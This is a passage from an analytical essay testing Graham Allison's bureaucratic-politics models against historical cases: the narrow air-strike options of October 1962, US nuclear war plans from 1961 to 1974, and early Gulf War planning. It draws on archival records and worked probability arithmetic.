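Officials advising on Vietnam reached the same kind of compromise. Gelb told Time that anyone who stayed within the consensus could get "his little piece of the pie". Officials who wanted serious negotiations got a pause in the bombing, and those who wanted more bombing got that too, although the two often worked against each other. Halperin attributed this partly to President Lyndon Johnson's wish for agreement, which encouraged compromises without clear priorities.

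Allison's device of placing one real alternative between two extremes is harder to document, because honest disagreement can produce the same list. The extremes may be what two groups of officials actually wanted, and the middle option their compromise. A list can also have extremes and no middle. At the first National Security Council meeting after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, President George H. W. Bush heard two military options: punitive strikes by carrier aircraft and a deployment of 100,000 to 200,000 troops. The deployment came from an existing contingency plan, so routine explains its place on the list at least as well as any attempt to make it look like the only serious choice by offering the strikes beside it.

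### Habit, goals and beliefs

Allison and Halperin's 1972 paper merged Models II and III into one account of bureaucratic politics. Bendor and Hammond call this "probably a step in the wrong direction", because neither model was clear enough to combine. To show the problem, they sort models of policymaking into 12 types by their assumptions. A model can have one decision-maker, several who share goals, or several whose goals conflict. The decision-makers can be perfectly or imperfectly rational, and their information can be complete or incomplete.

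Allison gave Model II conflicting goals that it does not need by writing of "parochial priorities" and organizational "imperialism". In Model III the goals clearly conflict, but the officials are shrewd strategists in some passages and muddle through in others. Both models can therefore end up describing many people of limited ability who pursue different goals. Someone using this merged version can explain any missing option by habit or by interest, and it is difficult to think of evidence that would count against it.

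The merger reflects a real connection, since the A-10 shows how a service's interests can affect which routines are available later. But an analyst can accept that interests influence routines and still test for each separately.

Bendor and Hammond's categories also separate two sources of disagreement. Officials may want different things, or they may want the same thing but have different information. Suppose that bombing the coastal guns would cost 40 lives. A night raid would cost 10 lives if the garrison is small and 100 if the enemy has reinforced it. If p is the probability of reinforcement, the expected cost of the raid is:

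10(1 − p) + 100p = 10 + 90p

The raid is therefore better whenever p is below one-third. A marine and an airman who both want only to save lives can still disagree about it. The marine has seen recent photographs of the garrison, puts p at 0.2, expects 28 deaths from a raid and recommends it. The airman has not seen them, puts p at 0.5, expects 55 deaths from a raid and recommends bombing.

Suppose that a different airman has seen the photographs and accepts the figure of 0.2, but minds his service losing the mission as much as 35 deaths. He scores the raid at 28 + 35 = 63 and also recommends bombing. The president hears the same advice from either airman. If a reliable spy then reports that the garrison is definitely small, the raid's expected deaths drop to 10. The airman who was short of information changes his mind, but the one with the service interest scores the raid at 10 + 35 = 45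 and still prefers to bomb.

Sharing information would solve the problem with the first airman, but with the second, the president would need someone else to write the options. Halperin's point about sincere belief makes the two cases harder to separate. An airman may care only about saving lives but be slow to believe good news about a raid because he has spent his career in bombers. His service's interest then influences his estimate of p, and he may not notice.

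### Whether a president has to bargain

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), the American political scientist Stephen Krasner rejected the idea that a president is one player among many. He pointed out that the president appoints the heads of departments, decides whose advice to hear, can dismiss people who disagree too much, and influences departments' budgets and staff morale. Bendor and Hammond likewise doubt that a president must bargain with subordinates he has chosen. Krasner thought the view he rejected was dangerous for democracy, because voters cannot sensibly punish a president for the actions of a bureaucracy he cannot control.

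Robert Art, another early critic, argued in 1973 that advisers whom a president has picked for their shared outlook are unlikely to press ideas contrary to his. If they all agree, it is probably because they held similar beliefs before the meeting. Hoyt also reports Art's complaint that Allison allowed for too many influences on an official. An analyst who can cite national, organizational, political or personal motives can always explain a position afterwards, but cannot predict when the organizational motive will decide it. In their 1999 edition, Allison and Zelikow made the milder claim that a post strongly influences an official's position but does not determine it.

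Krasner added that officials often do not take the positions their departments' interests would predict. In 1962, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were loyal to the president and had no departmental interests to defend over Cuba. In the Vietnam debates of 1966 and 1967, the Secretary of Defense argued for diplomacy while the Secretary of State defended the military's prerogatives. Krasner also cited McNamara's position in the missile crisis as much more peaceful than the Chiefs'. But on the first morning McNamara had argued for a wider strike, as the Chiefs did, so whether his example supports Krasner's point depends on the day chosen.

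Krasner writes that the military, by contrast, urged force "in Pavlovian fashion". This exception matters because officers write most of the options. His argument is also strongest for the people a president appoints personally, and presidents don't pick the colonels who draft plans. Krasner accepts that some options never reach the president, but he blames this on inattentive presidents. He argues that an attentive president can compel officials to produce alternatives, ask several departments at once or think of an option himself.

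Hoyt tries to settle the argument by limiting Model III to the cases where he thinks it is useful, in which a group makes the decision, no member can decide alone, and the members disagree. By this standard the missile crisis was a poor case for Allison to choose, because Kennedy decided on the blockade himself. A group of planners from several services, none of whom can overrule the others, would fit Hoyt's conditions much better than ExComm did.

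Monten and Bennett's study of the Gulf War supports a similar division. They find that the president dominated agenda-setting and the choice among options, and that bureaucratic politics best explains the behaviour of mid-level career officials and the writing of options. Open competition for budgets faded during the crisis and returned after the war, contrary to Halperin's suggestion that a crisis might intensify it. This evidence comes from one war and a president who took an unusually close interest in it.

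### Whether position predicts advice

Several scholars have checked whether officials' posts predict what they recommend. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied 16 international crises and concluded in 1977 that the most distinctive point of Allison and Halperin's theory "does not survive our analysis". Richard Betts compared the advice of American officers and civilians in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises*, published the same year. He found that officers were generally no keener than civilians to enter a conflict, but tended to want more force once the country was in one.

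Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, identified 61 occasions between the Eisenhower and Carter presidencies when a president and his advisers discussed using force abroad. He collected memos to the president and records of meetings the president attended, then divided them by speaker into 5,404 contributions from 176 people.

Schub tested whether officials' positions predict the policies they favor by comparing civilians in the Defense and State Departments. Using a method adapted from Betts, he judged which department wanted more aggressive action in each crisis. Defense civilians did in 30 per cent of cases, State Department officials did in 25 per cent, and there was no substantial difference in the rest. Some officials also switched sides. In 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia and Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird approved of it. Three years later Laird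 opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers consented.

Those percentages amount to roughly 18 crises against 15. With so few split cases, the Defense Department's underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 72 per cent. Schub's result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that position always decides policy, but it is consistent with position having a moderate influence.

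Schub found that advisers' bureaucratic positions affect the information they supply. He labelled 475 passages by hand according to whether they dealt mainly with an adversary's military strength or with political matters, such as its unity and resolve. He then used them to train a program to sort the remaining text, and it classified 88 per cent of passages correctly in tests. Advice from the Joint Chiefs and Defense civilians was mainly political in 21 per cent of cases, and the share was more than twice as high for the State Department. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, for example, Defense officials compared air strikes with mining harbours, while State Department officials discussed how the Soviets might react and how North Korea might respond to diplomacy.

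State Department officials also sounded less certain. Words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable" made up 5.6 per cent of what they said, compared with 5.0 per cent for everyone else. Schub attributes the difference partly to the subject, because aircraft and troops are easier to observe than a government's resolve. He also attributes it partly to the diplomats' expertise, which helps them recognize what they do not know about an adversary's politics. He found some support for a difference in temperament or departmental culture as well. If the same division of knowledge exists among the people who draft options, their list could favour military action without anyone intending it. The planners could state precisely which forces an attack would need and what it would destroy, but could say much less about what the enemy would do next.

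Schub's evidence is what advisers told presidents during crises, and he acknowledges that officials may defend their organizations' interests more when the president is not listening. He also left officers out of his comparison of policies because their combat experience and concern about casualties could complicate the effect of their position.

These studies also do not quite measure what Halperin's account implies about lists of options. An air force officer may want any attack to come from the air, and a marine may want a landing, whether or not either wants a war. In August 1990 Powell argued for the limited aim of defending Saudi Arabia, but insisted that any deployment include heavy ground forces. An analyst sorting advisers into hawks and doves would count him as a dove and miss his influence on the size of the options Bush received.

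## The air strike options of October 1962

Allison thought the US Air Force had shaped Kennedy's choices in 1962 by the way it wrote one option, the air strike on Cuba, which he called "a classic case of military estimates". In his 1968 account, ExComm soon narrowed the choice to an air strike or a blockade, and most members, including Kennedy, at first preferred the strike. They turned against it partly because a surprise attack would be a Pearl Harbor in reverse, and partly because they believed a surgical strike was impossible. Allison argued that this belief was mistaken and came from the Air Force.

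As Allison told it, ExComm left the details of the strike to the Air Force, which saw its task as getting rid of Communist Cuba and resented having been held back in 1961. Its planners already had contingency plans for Cuba, and they prepared one that would guarantee the destruction of every missile by bombing the missile sites, storage depots and airports. In deference to the Navy, they added the Cuban artillery facing the American naval base at Guantánamo. ExComm members were bewildered to hear that the strike might take 500 sorties. Air Force estimators did not examine a narrow strike in detail during the first week, because they believed the missiles were "mobile" and assumed that this required extensive bombing.

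According to Allison, civilian experts found in the second week that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days. The missiles were mobile only "in the sense that small houses are mobile". Planners then worked out a narrow strike and added it to the list of options, but Kennedy had already announced the blockade.

Allison wrote this long before historians could hear what the participants had said. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings, and Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, value the tapes for their candour, since only the president and possibly his brother knew about the taping. The evidence for the Joint Chiefs' own meetings is poorer, consisting of handwritten notes made in 1976 from transcripts that apparently no longer exist. Even so, historians can use the tapes and notes to follow the narrow strike option almost day by day.

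### The first day

On 15 October, the day before Kennedy learned of the missiles, the Chiefs and McNamara discussed how to invade Cuba. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 15*, McNamara objected to the 18 days of preparation in Plan 314, and the Chiefs discussed moving Marines from California to the East Coast. McNamara also told them that the president wanted no military action for three months.

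The next morning the Chiefs agreed to recommend surprise attacks on the missiles, airfields, torpedo boats, anti-aircraft missile sites and tanks, along with preparations for an invasion. Cuban tanks could not threaten the United States and mattered mainly if American troops were going to land. Their place on the list suggests that the Chiefs saw the new missiles in terms of the invasion plans they had discussed the day before, much as Allison's Model II would predict.

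The services disagreed about what should follow the attack. According to the State Department's notes for 16 October, the Army and Navy chiefs favoured an invasion, while the Air Force's representative hoped that efficient air strikes and a naval blockade might make one unnecessary. Taylor was also not convinced that an invasion had to follow. But they all wanted a broad list of targets, and that afternoon they agreed that they would rather do nothing than attack only the missiles.

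McNamara nevertheless described the narrow strike to Kennedy that evening. On the tape published by Naftali and Zelikow, he said that the Air Force could attack the missiles alone at 24 hours' notice, from Saturday onwards, with "a relatively small number of sorties". He added that the Chiefs strongly opposed this option. His figures were guesses, and during the meeting they changed to "probably several hundred sorties" and then to 50 to 100. For the widest attack he estimated 700 to 1,000 sorties a day for five days.

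Taylor opposed the narrow strike because it would leave the aircraft in Cuba intact. He argued that if the Soviets had supplied nuclear warheads for the missiles, they might have supplied them for aircraft too, and the Americans would have only one chance to catch those aircraft by surprise. The United States had never built defences in the south-east against low-flying attackers. Kennedy doubted that a conventional raid on Florida would do much damage, and he worried more about a wider war. Bundy supported Kennedy, saying that a small strike would make the punishment fit the crime.

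Kennedy told Taylor, "Let's not let the Chiefs knock us out on this one, General." He asked for preparations that would let him decide later whether to hit only the missiles or the aircraft as well. The narrow strike stayed under consideration because the president insisted on it, against the advice of the officers who would have to plan it.

The idea of a blockade instead of an attack came from civilians that day. In the 40 minutes before the evening meeting, McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, outlined three courses: a political approach, a blockade and military action. Under the blockade plan, the United States would stop offensive weapons from entering Cuba, openly watch the island from the air and threaten to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba made any offensive move. McNamara had already described the idea to the Chiefs that afternoon. They had wanted a blockade too, but in addition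 to an attack.

The outline was far from finished. When Bundy asked how the blockade would work, McNamara replied that the Navy would search every ship, and Bundy pointed out that it might have to shoot at any that refused to stop. The next day, *Gilpatric's handwritten notes of meeting, October 17* set out a sequence that began with letters to Khrushchev and Castro. If they did not give way, a state of war and a blockade of all vessels would follow. A *Standing Committee Paper* on the blockade, published by the State Department, also relied on a formal declaration of war. In that paper, the blockade was meant at least to keep out further offensive weapons and at most to bring down Castro. By the end of the week, officials had narrowed it to offensive weapons and were calling it a "quarantine".

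### Five strikes in one night

After the evening meeting, McNamara asked for sortie estimates for a series of strikes, starting with the missiles alone. He did not think they were all reasonable alternatives, but he wanted Kennedy to know roughly how large they would be. The operations section of the Joint Staff worked through the night and had the estimates below by Wednesday morning. They come from the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 17*. The MiGs were Soviet-built fighters and the IL-28s were light bombers.

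| Strike | Targets | Sorties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Missiles and nuclear storage sites | 52 |
| II | Strike I plus MiGs and IL-28s | 104 |
| III | Strike II plus other aircraft, anti-aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and missile boats | 194 |
| IV | All significant military targets except tanks | 474 |
| V | Strike IV plus tanks | 2,002 |

A military staff had therefore estimated the size of a narrow strike within about a day of Kennedy's first briefing. This weakens Allison's claim that nobody examined such a strike, but doesn't quite refute it, because he was writing about the Air Force's estimators and a sortie count is much less than a plan.

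The count was also poor because the staff had not explicitly included escorts, attacks on air defences, or flights to photograph the damage. When the staff raised the figures several days later, Taylor was furious because the White House had already seen the low ones. "You are defeating yourselves with your own cleverness, gentlemen," he told the Chiefs.

Civilians had meanwhile written papers using very similar numbers. The State Department's undated *First State Strategic Paper* arranges the possible actions from diplomacy up to invasion. It includes a single strike of 50 sorties, a larger one of 100 to 500 and a full-scale attack of 2,000 or more. The paper sees little political difference between 100 sorties and 500, but it treats the 50-sortie strike separately. It proposes carrying out that strike without warning and immediately calling for a summit with Khrushchev, to discourage him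 from retaliating.

The State Department's *Standing Committee Paper* on the limited strike develops the same idea over ten pages. The attack might take less than an hour, and the world might see it as proportionate to the threat. The paper compares a strike without warning with one that gave Khrushchev and Castro 24 hours' notice that some action was coming. It includes messages to both leaders and a public statement. It also gives the main military objection, that Castro could still attack a city such as Miami, and answers that he was unlikely to risk almost certain destruction, especially if Washington made clear at the time that the strike was limited to the known missile sites.

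These papers show that the narrow strike had serious support outside the military and that somebody had thought through its diplomacy. But they assumed the attack would be very small, which depended on figures the Joint Staff would soon withdraw.

On the same Wednesday, the Chiefs decided to put their opposition to a missiles-only strike in writing. According to the notes, they feared they might otherwise be blamed if things went wrong. This is the clearest sign of organizational self-protection in that week's records, though we would also expect it from officers who sincerely thought the strike would go wrong.

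On Thursday new photographs showed permanent sites for longer-range missiles, and opinion hardened. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 18* describe a plan to inform some allies, strike only the missile sites a day later, and then wait. Rusk rejected it, and the Defense Department rejected a version that gave Khrushchev about three days' notice. Taylor asked Kennedy whether they could discard the partial strike, and afterwards told the Chiefs that the meeting had settled on strike III, IV or V. The Chiefs had become slightly more flexible. On Tuesday they had preferred doing nothing to hitting only the missile sites, but now they said that if Kennedy chose that strike, he should add the IL-28 bombers.

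### Kennedy meets the Chiefs

Kennedy met the Chiefs on Friday 19 October and told them he saw no satisfactory alternative. His main fear was that the Soviets would answer an attack on Cuba by seizing West Berlin. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, thought a firm stand would deter them and compared a blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

When Kennedy distinguished between a strike on the missiles, a strike that included the aircraft and an invasion, LeMay told him that hitting only the missiles was not enough. LeMay said that Cuban aircraft could come in low and attack the south-eastern United States, so the strike had to include the aircraft, the radar, the communications, "the whole works". Kennedy replied that the aircraft had been there for some time and that the new problem was the missiles. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) also quotes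 LeMay as saying that the Air Force could be ready by Sunday but would prefer Tuesday, and that "We've had this plan for some time."

LeMay's remark supports Allison's claim that the Air Force was working from an existing plan. But Kennedy raised the narrow strike himself, and the officers told him why they opposed it, so they were hardly concealing it.

By Saturday the civilians who favoured an attack had come to share the Air Force's view. The State Department's *Paper, October 20* sets out a surprise strike on the missiles, anti-aircraft sites, high-performance aircraft and nuclear storage. A strike on the known missile sites alone was "no longer recommended even by those who first proposed it", because too many aircraft would survive. The drafters wanted to hit the build-up "as a whole complex, or not at all".

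On October 20, the fifth day of the crisis, McNamara told the National Security Council that Kennedy's advisers had drafted alternative courses of action because they disagreed, according to minutes published by the JFK Library. Kennedy chose to plan for a blockade, but he also revived the option of a narrow strike, which his military advisers and many civilians had rejected. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*, Taylor told the Chiefs that evening that they also had to be ready to attack the "missiles only", either without warning on Monday or Tuesday or after 24 hours' notice.

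### The figures of 21 October

On Sunday morning General Sweeney brought Kennedy a plan that set the number of aircraft for each target. According to the notes published by Teaching American History, the plan assigned about 8 aircraft to each of the 5 anti-aircraft missile sites near the missiles, and 12 to each of 3 MiG airfields, where they would attack any fighters that took off. That makes (5 × 8) + (3 × 12) = 76 aircraft, and replacements bring the total to about 100 sorties. Six aircraft would attack each of 32 to 36 launchers, for a total of 192 to 216 aircraft. Sweeney allowed about 250 sorties for this part, presumably to include spares.

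The strike on the missiles and their defences would therefore take about 350 sorties. Sweeney strongly recommended destroying the MiGs and IL-28s on the ground as well, which would raise the total to 500. His targets did not include the storage depots or the artillery near Guantánamo that Allison described, although the Chiefs had set aside other aircraft to protect the base.

The narrow strike had grown from 52 sorties to 350 in four days. Attacks on the defences accounted for about 100 of the extra sorties. Reconnaissance had also found more launchers, so there were now up to 36 to attack, compared with the 16 McNamara had counted on Tuesday evening. The number of aircraft for each launcher had roughly doubled, from about three to six.

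Planners chose how many aircraft to send against each launcher in Cuba according to how certain of success they wanted to be. Suppose that each aircraft has the same independent chance of destroying its launcher, and that six together have a 90 per cent chance. Each aircraft then has a chance of failure equal to the sixth root of 0.1, or about 0.68. Three aircraft would succeed with probability 1 − 0.68³, which is also about 0.68, and twelve with probability 0.99. Against 36 launchers, a 68 per cent chance of destroying each one would take 108 sorties, a 90 per cent chance 216 and a 99 per cent chance 432. These are not Sweeney's calculations, but they show how a planner who wants near certainty can make a strike much larger without adding targets.

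Allison saw the wish to guarantee success as an Air Force habit. It may have been, but a president would also want a high chance of destroying missiles that could carry nuclear warheads to American cities. The larger estimate removed much of the narrow strike's appeal. Kennedy had liked it because it would look limited, but it now needed 70 per cent as many sorties as the wide strike.

Sweeney was certain that the attack would be "successful", but he did not expect it to destroy all the known missiles. "The best we can offer you is to destroy 90% of the known missiles," Taylor told Kennedy. The Americans believed that about 48 missiles had reached Cuba, judging by the voyages of a Soviet ship, and had located about 30. The expected result was therefore:

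0.9 × 30 = 27 missiles destroyed

27 ÷ 48 = 56 per cent of the estimated total

About 21 missiles would survive the first strike, 3 that the Americans had located and 18 that they had not. Not all would be ready to fire, since the CIA thought that only 8 to 12 missiles in Cuba were operational. The total number of missiles was also uncertain. The 40 or so launchers would normally have had 80 missiles, and if all 80 had arrived, the strike would have destroyed only 34 per cent.

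The wide strike did not improve these figures. Its extra 150 sorties would destroy aircraft that might take part in a reprisal, but they would not find any of the 18 missing missiles. Taylor, Sweeney and McNamara all told Kennedy that more strikes would have to follow on later days and would inevitably lead to an invasion.

Timing was another difficulty. The operational missiles needed two and a half to four hours' notice to fire, including a final countdown of 20 to 40 minutes. Missile crews would have 10 minutes' warning of the first wave of American aircraft and 40 minutes' warning of the second. If a crew had already completed everything but the countdown, it might launch its missile before the second wave arrived.

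### Where the records disagree

Three accounts of the Sunday meeting give the same main numbers but differ on what they refer to. In the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, Taylor tells the Chiefs that Sweeney needed "an additional 150 planes to get the missiles" and 500 for the whole job. In the meeting notes, the extra 150 sorties are against the MiGs and bombers. The meeting notes are more likely to be right, because they break down the total by target, whereas the Chiefs' notes condense a second-hand report.

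The sources also disagree about who gave the 90 per cent figure. Allison credited Sweeney, and the meeting notes credit Taylor. In the Chiefs' notes, LeMay gives it that afternoon when asked about the chances of hitting the known targets. McCone's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* (1962) credits McNamara and Taylor. The officials may all have been repeating one staff estimate.

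More importantly, the accounts differ on what the 90 per cent meant. Taylor offered to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. McCone wrote that there could be no absolute assurance of destroying all the missiles and that McNamara and Taylor "indicated a 90 per cent probability", which sounds like a 90 per cent chance of destroying every one. If each of 30 missiles independently had a 0.9 chance of destruction, the chance of destroying all 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, each missile would need about a 99.6 per cent chance of destruction. Anyone who understood the figure as McCone apparently did would have thought the strike much safer than Taylor was promising.

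In all three accounts, Kennedy accepted the wider target list. In the meeting notes, he agreed that a strike should "probably" include the MiGs and IL-28s. Taylor reported him saying that if they struck, they would do the whole job. McCone recorded a decision that any strike must include at least the missile sites, the airfields and any necessary anti-aircraft sites. On Saturday Kennedy had asked for a missiles-only strike, but he gave it up on Sunday after hearing the plan.

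### What the "mobile" missiles ruled out

Allison was right that officials exaggerated how easily the Soviets could move the missiles. On 16 October General Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, told Kennedy that crews could set one up and fire it in six hours. Taylor said the missiles could "disappear almost at once" under the trees. In their notes to the tapes, Naftali and Zelikow point out that the medium-range missiles, the only mobile ones, were far too large to move into dense woods with all their equipment. American officials took a few more days to realize this.

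But on the tapes, officials mostly used the missiles' mobility as an argument for surprise. Taylor raised it when Robert Kennedy suggested announcing the discovery before attacking. LeMay told the president on the 19th that the missiles would disappear into the woods if he chose a blockade and diplomacy. On the 21st, McNamara and Taylor warned that the Soviets might move them if they had any notice of an attack. In each case the mistake weakened the case for alternatives to a surprise attack. It gave little reason to bomb the airfields as well, and the officers who wanted to bomb them cited the aircraft stationed there.

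The error did not create the doubt about success either. Taylor told Kennedy on the first evening that even the wide strike would "never get it all". LeMay was more optimistic than Allison's story suggests, telling Kennedy on the 19th, "I think we can guarantee hitting them." Allison called the 90 per cent limit false, but learning that the missiles took six days to move would not have revealed where the 18 undiscovered ones were.

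Zelikow later joined Allison in revising *Essence of Decision*, and the 1999 edition could draw on the tapes he had helped to publish. On the tapes, Kennedy and his advisers discuss the narrow strike repeatedly and openly, which is hard to reconcile with the 1968 account that the Air Force had simply excluded that option.

### The second week

Allison's claim that a narrower strike came back in the second week has some support. The State Department's *Paper prepared by Dillon's group, October 25* (1962), written at Bundy's request, is a scenario for attacking the missile bases and bombers. It suggests that a "sharp, possible one time action" might carry less risk of escalation. Including the bombers met part of the Chiefs' objection, so the plan was a compromise between the two strikes Kennedy had considered on the first day.

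The military kept planning for a large air strike, although a narrower one may have become available by 27 October. In an ExComm record reproduced by McGraw Hill, McNamara said that plans still called for 500 sorties against the anti-aircraft sites, the MiGs and the missiles. On 27 October the Chiefs recommended an attack that would begin with 1,080 sorties on the first day and lead to an invasion, according to a retrospective account in Time.

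### Why Kennedy did not get the strike he wanted

A narrow strike was possible, since McNamara offered one at 24 hours' notice, but no strike of any size was sure to destroy all the missiles. Kennedy's advisers sometimes treated feasibility and certainty of success as the same problem, and so did Allison when he wrote that doubts about success had effectively ruled out the surgical strike.

Lack of preparation explains only a short delay. On Tuesday evening there was no plan limited to the missiles, but the Joint Staff had a rough estimate by Wednesday morning, and Sweeney had a detailed plan by Sunday. Kennedy got these because he and McNamara kept asking. Their persistence fits the weaker version of the organizational-process account, as do the tanks on Tuesday's list, LeMay's remark about having had a plan for some time, and the growth of the strike to 350 sorties. The staff's habits seem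 to have affected the size of the option more than whether Kennedy could have one.

Service interest is harder to find. The Air Force stood to gain from a large air attack, and it was its representative who hoped that air power might make an invasion unnecessary. But the Army, Navy and Marine chiefs also wanted the wide strike, as did McNamara on the first morning and the civilians behind the scenario of 20 October. The Navy would run the blockade, so its chief, Admiral George Anderson, would have had reason to welcome it if he had mainly been promoting his service. He argued against it, and when he had to lead the team preparing it, he protested that this was like locking the barn door after the horse had been stolen.

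David Welch, who had written about the tapes with Blight, argued in *International Security* in 1992 that the crisis supported Allison's Models II and III much less than their reputation suggested, and that officials' posts were a poor guide to their advice. The historian Barton Bernstein, reviewing the 1999 edition in the same journal, thought that Kennedy dominated the decisions too much for a model of bargaining among players to fit. Bernstein had earlier challenged Allison's claim that, before the crisis, the bureaucracy had ignored Kennedy's order to remove American missiles from Turkey. He found no good evidence that Kennedy had given such an order. Historians also dispute Allison's claim that the Navy ran the blockade by its own routines and against Kennedy's wishes, but that dispute concerns how the Navy carried out an option, not how the option was written.

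The evidence best supports sincere judgement as the officers' reason. From Tuesday to Sunday, they gave Kennedy the same main objection, that the surviving aircraft could attack the United States. They also said this in private, and civilians with no service to defend came to accept it. The Chiefs' judgement still reflected their position, since they were responsible for defending the country against those aircraft, and they gave less weight than Kennedy did to what a larger attack might lead the Soviets to do in Berlin.

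## When leaders obtain options their staffs did not offer

Kennedy had sortie estimates for a narrow strike within about a day of asking, so no physical limit had kept that strike off his list. The same reasoning gives a general test, which we can call the second-planner test. If a leader insists on something new, or gives the problem to planners outside the original staff, and a workable option appears in time for the decision, then the original staff could have offered it.

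The hard part is making the option workable. The new planners must produce a full option, not just an idea, and the armed forces must be able to carry it out. The best evidence that they can is seeing them do it, but leaders rarely order more than one option, so most rival plans are never carried out.

Even if the second group succeeds quickly, leaders still won't know whether habit, service interest or honest doubt kept the option off the staff's list. They learn even less from a failure, because the second group may have lacked information that the staff had, such as recent photographs of the target.

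### Nuclear war plans, 1961 to 1974

In the summer of 1961, Khrushchev was demanding a new settlement for West Berlin, and American officials feared a war over the city. Their plan for nuclear war was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961), the text of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing for Kennedy that September, lists 14 options that differed only in how much time the forces had to prepare. The smallest would use 1,004 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons, and the largest would use 2,244 carrying 3,267.

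The plan was "designed for execution as a whole". Kennedy could spare most targets in Eastern Europe, or order no direct attacks on cities, but the briefing warned of "grave risks" if he carried out only part of the plan. Later waves of aircraft depended on what earlier ones had destroyed. Nobody could quickly rework the plan once he ordered it carried out, and weapons held back might not survive. The Chiefs also doubted that the Soviets could tell a limited attack from a total one, because so many military targets were near cities.

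Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist who had recently joined Bundy's staff, wrote an alternative. Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, proposed planning a surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range bombers and missiles alone. He counted 46 home bases for the bombers, 26 bases they could stage through, and 16 aiming points at missile sites. The staging bases could wait an hour, which left 46 + 16 = 62 points for the first wave. He assumed that 21 of these were close enough to 21 others for one bomber to hit both, so the attack needed:

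62 − 21 = 41 bombers

About 55 aircraft (41 ÷ 0.75) would have to enter Soviet airspace to allow for losing a quarter of them on the way. Kaysen thought the first raid would probably kill not much more than 500,000 people. By his figures, the existing plan would kill 37 per cent of the Soviet population even if only the forces on alert took part.

Kaysen called his alternative "crude and sketchy". He assumed that the bombers could fly in low undetected and lose none to air defences. If they missed 5 per cent of the 62 points, about three bomber bases or missile aiming points would survive. He knew that only detailed studies and exercises could show whether the raid was feasible, and he asked that the military carry them out.

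According to the historian William Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, Kennedy received a summary on 19 September, and Taylor sent a list of questions to General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Lemnitzer replied on 11 October that the existing plan was better than any before it. He accepted the need for flexibility, but said that forces that might not survive a Soviet attack could not be held back for selective use. Kennedy still had no alternative to the massive attack. Kaysen had produced an idea with some arithmetic, but nobody did the studies he wanted, so we cannot say whether it would have become an option.

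The next version of the plan had five options, which remained much the same into the 1970s. Burr (2005) reports in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* that in 1971 even the smallest called for about 3,200 weapons, and the largest about 4,200. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, heard a briefing on the plan in January 1969, a week after taking office, and Kissinger began asking for something smaller.

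The Chiefs answered that the plan needed no change. Burr explains in *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War* that they thought a small attack on Soviet missile bases might provoke a large reply, because the Soviets would launch their vulnerable weapons before losing them. That reply could destroy American forces that the main plan depended on. Air Force officers and analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, were already studying selective strikes, but nobody senior at the Pentagon backed them.

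The United States had the weapons for a small nuclear strike, but its command system was also an obstacle. A Pentagon study that Kissinger requested in 1969 found that the country could carry out a preplanned attack well, but that its command centres were not survivable or capable enough to run a limited nuclear war.

The breakthrough came from inside the Pentagon, where in early 1972 Laird asked John Foster, the research director, to lead a review of targeting. By the middle of that year, his panel had worked out the concept of limited options using small numbers of weapons. Kissinger then ordered a wider review, also under Foster. Its members included a CIA official and a general from the Joint Staff (National Institute for Public Policy, 2023). In August 1973 the Joint Staff's director estimated that expanding the options would take up to two years, partly because planners did not know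 which targets mattered most. On 17 January 1974 Nixon signed a directive ordering a wide range of limited options.

Even then he had a policy but few new options. Planners stalled, and in mid-1975 Kissinger complained, "They can't do it." The revised plan that took effect in early 1976 still consisted mainly of large attacks. Kissinger had made the planners' job harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option* describes a 1974 memo in which he found many of the limited options "too timid", because a mild strike might persuade an enemy to carry on.

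Some small options existed by 1977. In *Secretary Brown’s Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*, Brzezinski sent President Jimmy Carter a list of approved limited options that American forces could execute. He thought the procedure for a limited nuclear operation was "not very realistic", since the Soviets said they would attack command centres first. Burr notes that later plans included options of between 2 and 120 weapons, which was close to what Kissinger had wanted.

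The nuclear evidence is therefore mixed. Small strikes could be planned, and the Chiefs' resistance helps explain why planning them took so long. But a president who wanted one during a crisis in 1970 could not have had it properly planned in time, so for him the strong version of Allison's claim would have been nearly true.

### The Gulf War plans of 1990

On 2 August 1990, Bush heard two options, carrier air strikes and a large deployment. Cheney thought the choice was too narrow. That day he told two officers on his staff, Admiral Bill Owens and Colonel Garry Trexler, to get more options from their services, especially for immediate air strikes. Powell told Owens to stop "freelancing" and go through Schwarzkopf. By one account that Monten and Bennett cite, Cheney then told Powell there could be no more "stalling". On 4 August, Schwarzkopf briefed Bush on an option that used only air strikes.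 By then Bush was leaning towards the deployment, and Cheney opposed relying on air power alone.

A fuller air plan came from outside Schwarzkopf's command. On 8 August he telephoned the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff in Washington, and asked for help with a bombing plan. A group under Colonel John Warden wrote one called Instant Thunder. It proposed six days of intensive bombing against targets that included Iraq's leaders, command centres, electricity, oil refineries and troops in Kuwait. Lieutenant Colonel Richard King (1995), in *Where You Stand Depends Upon What (or Whether) You Fly*, points out that planning the bombing was the job of the air commander in the Gulf. He writes that Powell and Schwarzkopf approved the plan in principle within two weeks of the invasion, before the other services had contributed much. Monten and Bennett say it was presented to Schwarzkopf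 slightly later, on 19 August.

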